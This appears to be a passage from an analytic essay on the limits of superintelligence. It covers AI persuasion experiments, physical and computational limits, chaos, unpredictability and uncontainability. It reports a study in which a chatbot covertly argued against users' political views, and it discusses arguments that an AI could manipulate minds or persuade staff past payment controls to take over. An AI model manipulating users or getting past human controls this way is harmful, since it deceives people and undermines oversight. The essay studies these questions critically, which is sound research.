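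The human persuaders were unusually good. Some were the top performers in a tournament of 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy positions and spent about eight hours preparing. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Prizes for the best persuaders were up to £1,000.

Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI systems averaged 13.9 across the first two experiments. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average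 by more than chance could explain.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation between groups in average persuasive effect. The team's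 earlier paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), also linked the number of checkable claims to persuasion and found that supplying information was the most effective strategy.

Giving people information is a very familiar way to persuade them. But the experiments were not a thorough search for unknown ways, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information. They also don't know why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, which fits the last explanation well.

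The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

People also have to discuss a subject with a chatbot before it can change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 American voters. One group's chatbot behaved normally for four weeks, then began to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one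 conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the 1 point from zero. The main obstacle was a lack of chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and by the end 60 percent had seen a mention.

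Even if the whole effect came from that 60 percent, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. Even so, Velez and colleagues make a good case that experiments with paid participants exaggerate how much a chatbot can influence people who never asked to discuss politics.

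### Uneven leads

AI is clearly more persuasive than human experts, mostly because it cites facts, which people also do. Its most original work, in algorithms, has so far saved hardly any time in practice, partly because the old algorithms were already close to the best possible. Limits of this kind apply to any intelligence.

AI's ability also drops sharply just outside the tasks it does well. KataGo could beat every professional in normal play but lose to an amateur who surrounded a ring of stones. DeepMind's weather model beat the official forecasts of a hurricane's path but not of its strength. Chatbots that could change people's minds in fourteen minutes of open argument had almost no effect over eight weeks when they had to wait for the user to bring up the subject.

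## What limits the means that any intelligence can find?

Even the best possible air conditioner would need electricity. Under the laws of thermodynamics, an air conditioner keeping a bedroom at 20°C when it is 35°C outside can remove at most about 19.5 units of heat for each unit of electrical energy it uses. Ordinary machines remove three or four. By designing a better air conditioner, a superintelligent engineer might therefore cut the electricity bill by about four fifths, but never by 99 percent.

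The household could still lower its bill by insulating the roof, because the machine would then have less heat to remove. Thermodynamics limits how efficiently the machine can remove heat, but not how much heat gets into the house. People who disagree about the limits of intelligence often disagree about how common it is to find another means that avoids a limit in this way.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, list limits that would apply even to artificial superintelligence. They define this as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They think AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, but warn that their list rarely settles practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

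### Physical law

No message can travel faster than light, so someone steering a Mars rover from Earth has to wait at least six minutes to see what a command did. Any computer needs at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at room temperature.

Physicists could be wrong about some of these laws, and Bostrom's superintelligence might exploit undiscovered phenomena. But new physics has mostly preserved well-tested predictions, and engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein replaced it. A stronger objection is that the limits are usually far off or easy to work around. Computers use thousands of times more energy than the minimum for erasing bits, and engineers dealt with the signal delay to Mars by building rovers that can steer themselves.

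### Computational hardness

Some problems have no general solution. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Many other problems have a solution, but finding it may take too long. A delivery van with 20 stops has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 39 years. With 25 stops it would need about 250 million years.

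Cleverer methods are much faster than checking every route, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of stops. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The van's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

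One can also settle for a solution that is nearly the best. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two classes in a way that separates as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half of those pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to separate about 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best split. For decades nobody could improve that guarantee or show that improving it was hard.

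The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, offered an explanation. It concerns systems made up of a large set of unknowns and a list of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these systems, 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied at once, and in others no more than 1 percent. According to the conjecture, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard if each unknown can take enough different values. Researchers had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more than 87.8 percent in the school's problem is also NP-hard, as is improving on the standard approximations to many other problems.

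OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October 2026, in the same release as the faster multiplication algorithm. So a more capable searcher confirmed one suspected limit and disproved another. People had believed that nobody could multiply faster than n log n mainly because decades of attempts had failed. The only limit that is easy to prove is about n steps, because an algorithm has to read the numbers. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had made the same mistake in 1960, when he conjectured that multiplication needs about n² steps. Within a week, a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster way.

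OpenAI's November proof about the Fourier transform moved the known limit and showed that it can't move any further, at least for the standard type of method the proof covers.

Another limit may not hold. Genewein and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Refuting it would not refute P ≠ NP, because the time could grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any fixed power of the number of unknowns.

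Genewein and colleagues point out that the limits set by computational hardness often concern the worst case, and that practical methods often do far better. In 2006, for example, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route is shorter. A company that wants its van on the road by eight o'clock may also accept a route 1 percent longer than necessary. Provided P ≠ NP, the hardness results rule out a fast method that works on every possible input, but few goals require one.

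### Chaos and the pinball table

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until prediction fails. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculated how quickly this happens on a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, and three round disks with a radius of 2 cm stand on it in a triangle, with gaps of 5 cm between them. The player wants the ball to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

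Suppose the ball travels parallel to the intended path but a tiny distance d to one side. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a surface turned by an angle of at least d/R from the one it would have hit, where R is the disk's radius. It bounces off at twice that angle from the intended path. By the time it has crossed the gap, L, to the next disk, it is at least 2L/R times as far off course as before. For these disks, 2L/R is 5.

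error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × initial error

The table starts from an error the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Minimum error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk may miss it completely. The player can't start with a much smaller error, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the player already knows the simple geometry that the ball follows. Better equipment helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce, and placing it a million times more precisely lets the player track it for only eight more bounces.

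*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in almost every domain. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a forum post, replies that this type of argument proves too much, because it applies just as well to humans. For example, people can't predict turbulence in detail, but airliners fly through it every day.

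In Heninger's own account of professional pinball, good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so it spends little time among the disks. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans rather than predictions, and that it would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

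Another way to deal with chaos is to keep observing and correcting. The limit of 12 bounces applies to a prediction made at the start. A player who could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead.

Neither reply removes the limit. If a goal depends on the thirteenth bounce and the player can't touch the ball, any intelligence can only guess. AI Impacts sensibly concludes on its wiki that chaos makes extra intelligence less useful than one might expect, but not nearly useless. People also haven't reached the limit in every area. Weather is chaotic, but DeepMind's cyclone model still added a day of warning in 2026.

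### Missing information

A spy can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Every message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so no intelligence could work out the right one from the text alone. An eavesdropper could still get the message by other means, such as bribing whoever keeps the key.

However intelligent scientists are, they still have to collect data. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives particle physics as an example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He says physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. He isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

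It is harder to say how much an agent could do with the information people already have. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) approaches this question through research on human experts. A 2016 draft of the paper describes a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a given date. The organisers scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and a person who always answers "50 percent" gets 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. Their forecasts for 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' for 100 days ahead. They even beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, so a lack of information can't have been the analysts' only problem.

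Sotala suggests that memory partly limits the means people can find. People imagining how a situation will develop usually handle about three causes and six steps, while a computer model can include thousands of variables. He also argues that human brains stopped evolving to be larger for reasons such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brain cells use, so it would be an odd coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that size.

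A long study of political experts found that their long-range predictions were no better than ordinary newspaper readers'. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible, and asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Sotala replies that predictability depends partly on the forecaster, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

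Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that allows for every possibility, but that it might adapt to events faster than its human opponents, as a good player does in a game. In the draft, he also called a takeover within days or weeks plausible, but the revised conclusion omits that claim. The more cautious version fits his evidence better. The tournament results show that some people predict much better than others from similar information, but not how much better than the best people any predictor could be.

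### The time that experiments and construction take

Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much a task benefits from a bit more intelligence when everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force, which gains little by hiring more pilots if it has too few planes. In biology, he writes, cells and animals can only grow so fast, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A large project such as curing a cancer may therefore take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

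Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. If an AI did all the thinking instantly but ran the same experiments, development would still take six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. If better hypotheses also let the AI skip experiments that account for two thirds of the waiting, development would take two years.

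Amodei thinks much of biology works like this. He points to CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that more talented researchers could speed up discoveries of this importance by a factor of ten or more. But he chose CRISPR with hindsight, and plenty of other curiosities from the 1980s have not proved useful.

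Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape in minutes, which can save months in the laboratory. But it learned to do this from more than 100,000 measured shapes, which took decades of experiments to collect. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can yet simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to make studying the real ones unnecessary, and that making better chips also takes time.

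One commenter on the forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to the view that they are permanent, but the commenter doesn't identify a way around any of them. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of them eventually, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace tests on live animals. So the dispute is largely about how fast this will happen.

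### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, so discoveries take more research over time. His clearest example is the computer chip. Manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end this pace took roughly 18 times as much research as it had at the start. Thorstad also notes that many abilities have improved only steadily, as the Hex programs did, while computing power grew exponentially.

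The 18-fold increase in research effort was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI multiplied the research effort by ten, chip design would initially go ten times as fast, and progress would slow to its old pace only after about 17 more doublings. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, is growing about tenfold a year.

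That calculation assumes that computation can replace researchers and that research never has to wait for a factory or an experiment. It also treats chips as typical, though other fields may get harder faster. Genewein and colleagues describe two competing exponential trends and say it is hard to measure early on which is growing faster. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt endless acceleration, but a much weaker reason to think that better means will stop appearing soon.

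### Other agents and the difference between intelligence and power

It is mathematically certain that someone who plays rock, paper, scissors completely at random will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. But people are bad at being random, and an opponent who noticed a pattern in their moves could win on average. The opponent could also suggest a different game in which skill helps, such as chess.

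In most contests, both sides can improve. Sotala notes that if someone builds a general AI, other people will probably already have specialised AI systems, some of which could help detect and counter it. An AI that finds better ways to break into computers may face defenders who use AI to fix the vulnerabilities. The AI could then find much more ingenious means without succeeding more often.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that modern people are more powerful than ancient people because of knowledge, tools and institutions, not better brains. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system. For example, an AI that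 made itself twice as clever still couldn't move money out of a company's bank account on its own if two employees had to approve every payment.

A clever AI might be able to persuade the two employees. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, disputes both predictions. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers cast some doubt on the prediction about persuasion. But giving part of a small bonus to charity is a much less serious act than approving a fraudulent payment, and the chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks changed hardly anyone's mind.

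The words "and should be" make the claim partly a recommendation. Limits such as payment approvals, access controls and clinical trial rules hold only as long as people maintain them. Companies may choose to drop these limits because they slow the AI down.

### Which limits bind every intelligence?

Mathematical proofs limit every intelligence, but only when their assumptions hold. The one-time pad is unbreakable if the key is random and secret, and random play is unbeatable if it really is random. An agent trying to get past such a limit will look for an assumption that fails in practice, and when people are involved, it will often find one. The known laws of physics are almost as firm a limit, and so is the growth of errors in chaotic systems, which follows from them.

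NP-hardness is a slightly less certain limit, because it is a barrier only if P ≠ NP. The confirmation of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't change that, although it shows that many approximation problems are as hard as the exact problems they replace. People's failure to find something better is, on its own, much weaker evidence of a limit, as the n log n bound for multiplication showed.

Scarce data, slow experiments and the growing effort needed to find new ideas determine how long an intelligence takes to achieve something and how much it costs, but they don't set a fixed limit on what it can eventually achieve. The time and cost can matter just as much as such a limit to a patient who needs a drug this year.

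## In what ways can a means lie beyond human understanding?

A means can obey every known law of physics and still baffle the people who see it. It may be unforeseen, unrecognised, unexplained or unexplainable, and each of these claims needs different evidence. All four depend on the observer, so a means that baffled people in one century may later be taught in schools.

### Four degrees

An unforeseen means is one that nobody thinks of in advance but that people understand once they see it. Suppose a family in the 10th century had never thought of cooling their living room by running a nearby stream through it. A visitor could explain the idea in a sentence. To call a means unforeseen, one would want a record of what people proposed before they saw it and some sign that they now understand it. The family should be able to say, for example, that a warm stream wouldn't help.

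An unrecognised means is one that people would not expect to work, even if they saw the whole design, until they learned further facts. An air conditioner would be an unrecognised means for the same family. The way to test for this is to show competent people the design and record their predictions before anyone switches the machine on, because afterwards everyone knows whether it works. If they expect it to fail and a new fact changes their minds, they had not recognised the means.

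A means is unexplained when tests or a machine check have shown that it works but nobody can say why. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each remedy to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, but nobody knew why until chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930. Evidence that a means is unexplained includes both repeated success and serious but failed attempts to explain it. A means that nobody has tried to explain may simply be new.

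An unexplainable means is one that no human could come to understand, whatever help they had. The clearest examples come from other species. A chimpanzee can learn that a box on the wall blows cold air, but presumably no teacher could get it to understand why. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree and could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Whether any means is beyond humans in this way is an open question, and failed explanations can't settle it. By 1900, people had failed for 150 years to explain why lemons cure scurvy, but chemists explained it about three decades later. Showing that a means is unexplainable would require an argument that every explanation of it exceeds some limit of the human mind, and that notes, computers and patient teaching can't extend that limit.

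A means can also move from one category to another. If the 10th-century family saw an air conditioner running, they would see that it worked, and it would go from unrecognised to unexplained. If they then learned some physics, they would understand it, and it would no longer be in either category. So people may still be able to understand a means that they don't understand yet.

### Vingean unpredictability

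A chess novice who plays Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win. The example comes from *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the novice could predict every move, she could play as well as Stockfish by making the moves she predicted. Her inability to predict them is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, an editor rejected the story and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

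The novice can be sure of the result but not of the moves, even though the moves determine the result, because she can't work out where each sequence of moves leads. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the novice has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her predictions of the next move are then the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably not if Deep Blue does.

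To predict the result, she also has to know the goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will reach the airport because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. If the friend secretly wanted to go to the beach, the same skill and local knowledge would take them there. Someone who doesn't know an AI's goal can predict only that the AI will probably achieve it.

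Even a novice can predict some of a strong chess program's moves, such as taking back a piece when there is one obvious way to do it. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a model of how often players of a given rating choose the moves that a computer prefers. In that model, agreeing with the computer on one standout move means much less than agreeing with it when many moves are nearly equal. Prediction is hardest in the second kind of position.

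Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader objected there that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. This is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes for each move. A person who checked one position a second would need more than a thousand years to predict one move. The principle applies to what people can foresee unaided and in a reasonable time.

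### Cognitive uncontainability

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game because she can't imagine everything it might do there, though she can easily contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

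Greater intelligence is the usual cause, but an AI less capable than people overall may also surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to handle. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind. A surprising solution is therefore poor evidence that a system is smarter than its makers.

In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that the observer lacks. Without those facts, the observer would not expect some of the agent's strategies to work even after seeing them. Such an agent therefore finds means that the observer would not recognise, in addition to the unforeseen means that any uncontainable agent finds. Yudkowsky writes that people "wouldn't understand" such strategies if they glimpsed them in advance, but he means a glimpse without an explanation. This definition leaves open whether people could learn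 the missing facts.

### The air conditioner

Someone from the 10th century who studied the blueprint of an air conditioner would see a loop of pipe, some coils, a fan and a pump, but nothing to suggest cold air. To predict the cold air, they would need roughly the following facts, in this order because most depend on earlier ones.

1. Cooling a room means taking heat out of it, and heat by itself flows only from hotter things to colder ones.
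2. Gases are matter. A sealed pipe can hold a gas, and a pump can raise its pressure.
3. Compressing a gas makes it hotter, and letting it expand makes it colder.
4. A liquid takes up heat when it evaporates and gives that heat off when it condenses. Raising the pressure raises the temperature at which this happens.
5. Some substances boil far below room temperature. Propane, for example, boils at −42°C. As ZME Science explains, a good refrigerant has a low boiling point and absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates.
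6. One fluid can therefore evaporate indoors at low pressure, at perhaps 5°C, and condense outdoors at high pressure, at perhaps 50°C. As the magazine Discover describes it, compression makes the refrigerant hotter than the outdoor air, which can then carry the heat away. Moving heat from a cooler place to a hotter one takes energy, so something has to keep driving the compressor.
7. An electric current in a coil of wire produces a magnetic force that can turn a shaft, and wires can bring the current from far away.

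People in the 10th century had a hint of the fourth fact, since they knew that water stays cool in a porous clay jar. They didn't know about the connection with pressure, which matters more than electricity. Someone who knew the first six facts could predict that the machine would produce cold air even with a waterwheel, which was common at the time, in place of the motor. Knowing only about electricity would let them predict that the shaft would turn, but not that anything would get colder.

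Secondary schools teach all of this, and a 10th-century adult of ordinary ability could presumably have learned it. The air conditioner was therefore unrecognised rather than unexplainable. But the family with the hot house couldn't have asked for the right lesson, because they had no reason to suspect that pressure was related to temperature.

### Rich domains

An argument for expecting more such surprises starts from the complexity of the world. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best ones, and its known rules don't let people easily establish that some event or goal is out of reach.

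Chess is the usual example. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes logical chess, in which the board and the two players are the whole universe and the rules are its laws of physics, from chess in the real world. Nobody can search every game of logical chess, but we can still be sure that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, or move the pieces while he isn't looking. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go.

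Arbital also gives a looser test, by which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Logical chess passes that test, although Yudkowsky says it is not a rich domain. Passing the looser test is enough for a domain to produce unforeseen means, such as a brilliant sacrifice. Unrecognised means also require rules that the observer doesn't know, and logical chess has none.

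Yudkowsky's main candidate for a domain with unknown rules is the human mind. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded, he points to optical illusions, hypnosis and the afterimages that follow a bright light. He expects a superintelligence to defeat people in this domain by "magic", meaning a strategy whose success they couldn't explain even if they saw it. Minds are a sensible place to look for unknown rules, but an optical illusion shows only that brains have quirks nobody would have guessed. It doesn't show that some quirk would let an AI control a person's decisions. The chatbots that out-persuaded champion debaters seem to have done so mostly by making more factual claims.

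### Past ignorance that nobody noticed

The other main argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have put a sensible limit on the technology of the 20th, and did not know how much they were missing. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the rules that matter.

Scientists have made the same mistake much more recently. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had most probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have kept it hot for longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet discovered. Kelvin was right that energy is conserved, but his list of energy sources was incomplete, a possibility he had allowed for.

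The historical argument is open to the objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised about power, that modern people owe their advantage to accumulated knowledge and tools, not better brains. According to the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education centre, the air conditioner originated in a Brooklyn printing house, where summer heat and humidity made the paper expand and shrink. Willis Carrier, the engineer who dealt with the problem, could draw on more than two hundred years of research on gases. A genius born in 950 would hardly have invented it alone. History therefore supports the claim that people with more knowledge find means that people with less knowledge can't recognise. It is much weaker evidence that greater intelligence alone has this effect.

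The chimpanzee in the tree seems a better comparison, because chimpanzees and humans do differ in intelligence. But a human who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't build a helicopter either. Human intelligence made helicopters possible by letting people learn from one another, and even then it took people many thousands of years to build one.

A defender can reply that if knowledge alone created such a gap between equal brains, a better brain that also gathered knowledge would create a wider one. This is plausible, but how quickly the gap would appear depends on which facts are easy to find. Someone in the 10th century with a good pump and some patience could have discovered that compressed air heats up. Electric motors required a steady current, which nobody had until Alessandro Volta built his battery in 1800.

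### Known chemistry, silent skies and AlphaZero

In some domains, people know the rules well enough to rule out certain means. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. But physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in a particle accelerator, by knocking three protons out of the nucleus. The limit on chemical reagents still holds, but an alchemist who concluded from it that lead could never be turned into gold would have been wrong. Kelvin made the same kind of mistake when he estimated the Sun's age.

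The Fermi paradox is a second argument against strong uncontainability. The universe is vast and old, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, beings from a distant galaxy could have reached Earth by now, so their absence is some evidence that no intelligence can travel that fast. The evidence is weak because there may be no other civilisations. It also bears only on means whose effects people could notice across such distances, which excludes means such as a new drug or a new way of deceiving people.

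The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar because they would have to obey the same physics. For example, any power plant it built would probably be a kind humans had at least considered. The post's main evidence is AlphaZero's chess. The program taught itself, yet it rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries. It occasionally made baffling moves, but for many of these, an expert who played out a few variations could explain why the move was a leading candidate, though not necessarily why it was better than the runner-up.

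That is good evidence about unforeseen means, most of which people seem able to follow afterwards. It is weak evidence about unrecognised ones, since chess has no hidden rules for a program to exploit. A reply to the post makes a similar point by comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. The best play looks less familiar in richer games, and the real world is richer than all three. On balance, people today seem most like the 10th-century family in fields where they know least about the mechanisms, such as psychology and much of biology. In ordinary chemistry and mechanics, a superintelligence's means are more likely to be surprising combinations of rules that people already know.

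### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
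3. Making the same decisions would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* describes earlier arguments of this kind as brief and rather informal, and restates the proof in terms of models of the world. A more intelligent agent has a more accurate model of its surroundings and acts on that model. A less intelligent agent could predict those actions only by reproducing the better model with its own worse one, which is impossible.

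Both versions rule out a predictor who is always right, but neither shows how often a predictor must be wrong. A person who correctly guessed 99 of a program's next 100 decisions and missed one would not be a counterexample. The restated version also assumes too much, because predicting an action doesn't always require the agent's whole model. A patient with a broken leg can predict that the surgeon will order an X-ray without knowing any surgery. The second step in Yampolskiy's proof holds only for people working unaided, because someone with a copy of the program could often predict its decisions by running the copy. Yampolskiy (2020) described the conclusion accurately in the subtitle of the journal version, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

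Yampolskiy accepts that the proof also leaves room for predictions about results. He quotes Bostrom, who suggested that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict a good deal about the world it would create. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Finally, he cites research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes whose details can be worked out only by running them step by step. Some of these processes are still predictable on a large scale, much as a cook can tell when water will boil without tracking its molecules.

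*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that engineers don't need a procedure that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. They only need to know about the program they are building, and they can design it to be easier to predict. This answers Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence because no such procedure exists. CSER adds that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

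Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this follows only if safety requires predicting every action. A novice who can't predict an ordinary chess program's next move can still be certain that it won't empty her bank account, because she knows what the program can affect. A strongly uncontainable agent could undermine that knowledge, but the proof gives no reason to think such an agent is possible. The proof also concerns only what people can foresee, and Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability. A grandmaster may fail to predict a move by AlphaZero but understand it ten minutes later.

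## Has AI already found means that nobody understands?

AI has done this several times, if understanding a means includes being able to say why it works. Computer searches and AI systems have produced circuits, detector designs and mathematical proofs that passed every check but that nobody could explain at the time. These were unexplained means, in the terms used above. People have since explained parts of most of them, and there is so far no argument that any of them is impossible for people to explain.

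### Thompson's evolved circuit

The best-known early case came from a program nothing like a modern AI. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a signal switching on and off 1,000 times a second from one switching 10,000 times a second. An engineer would normally time the pulses against a clock, but Thompson didn't supply one. He used a chip that software can rewire and limited the circuit to 100 of its cells. A program generated 50 random wirings, ran each on the real chip, scored how well it separated the two signals, and made the next 50 by mixing and slightly altering the best ones. After a few thousand rounds, the program had produced a circuit that separated the signals almost perfectly.

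Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones the circuit needed. Most were idle, but the circuit worked less well when he held constant a few cells that had no connected path to the output. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electromagnetic fields. Chip designers normally design around such effects, but the program selected circuits only by their scores, so it kept whatever helped. The circuit worked only within a narrow range of temperatures, and it did worse on another part of the same chip.

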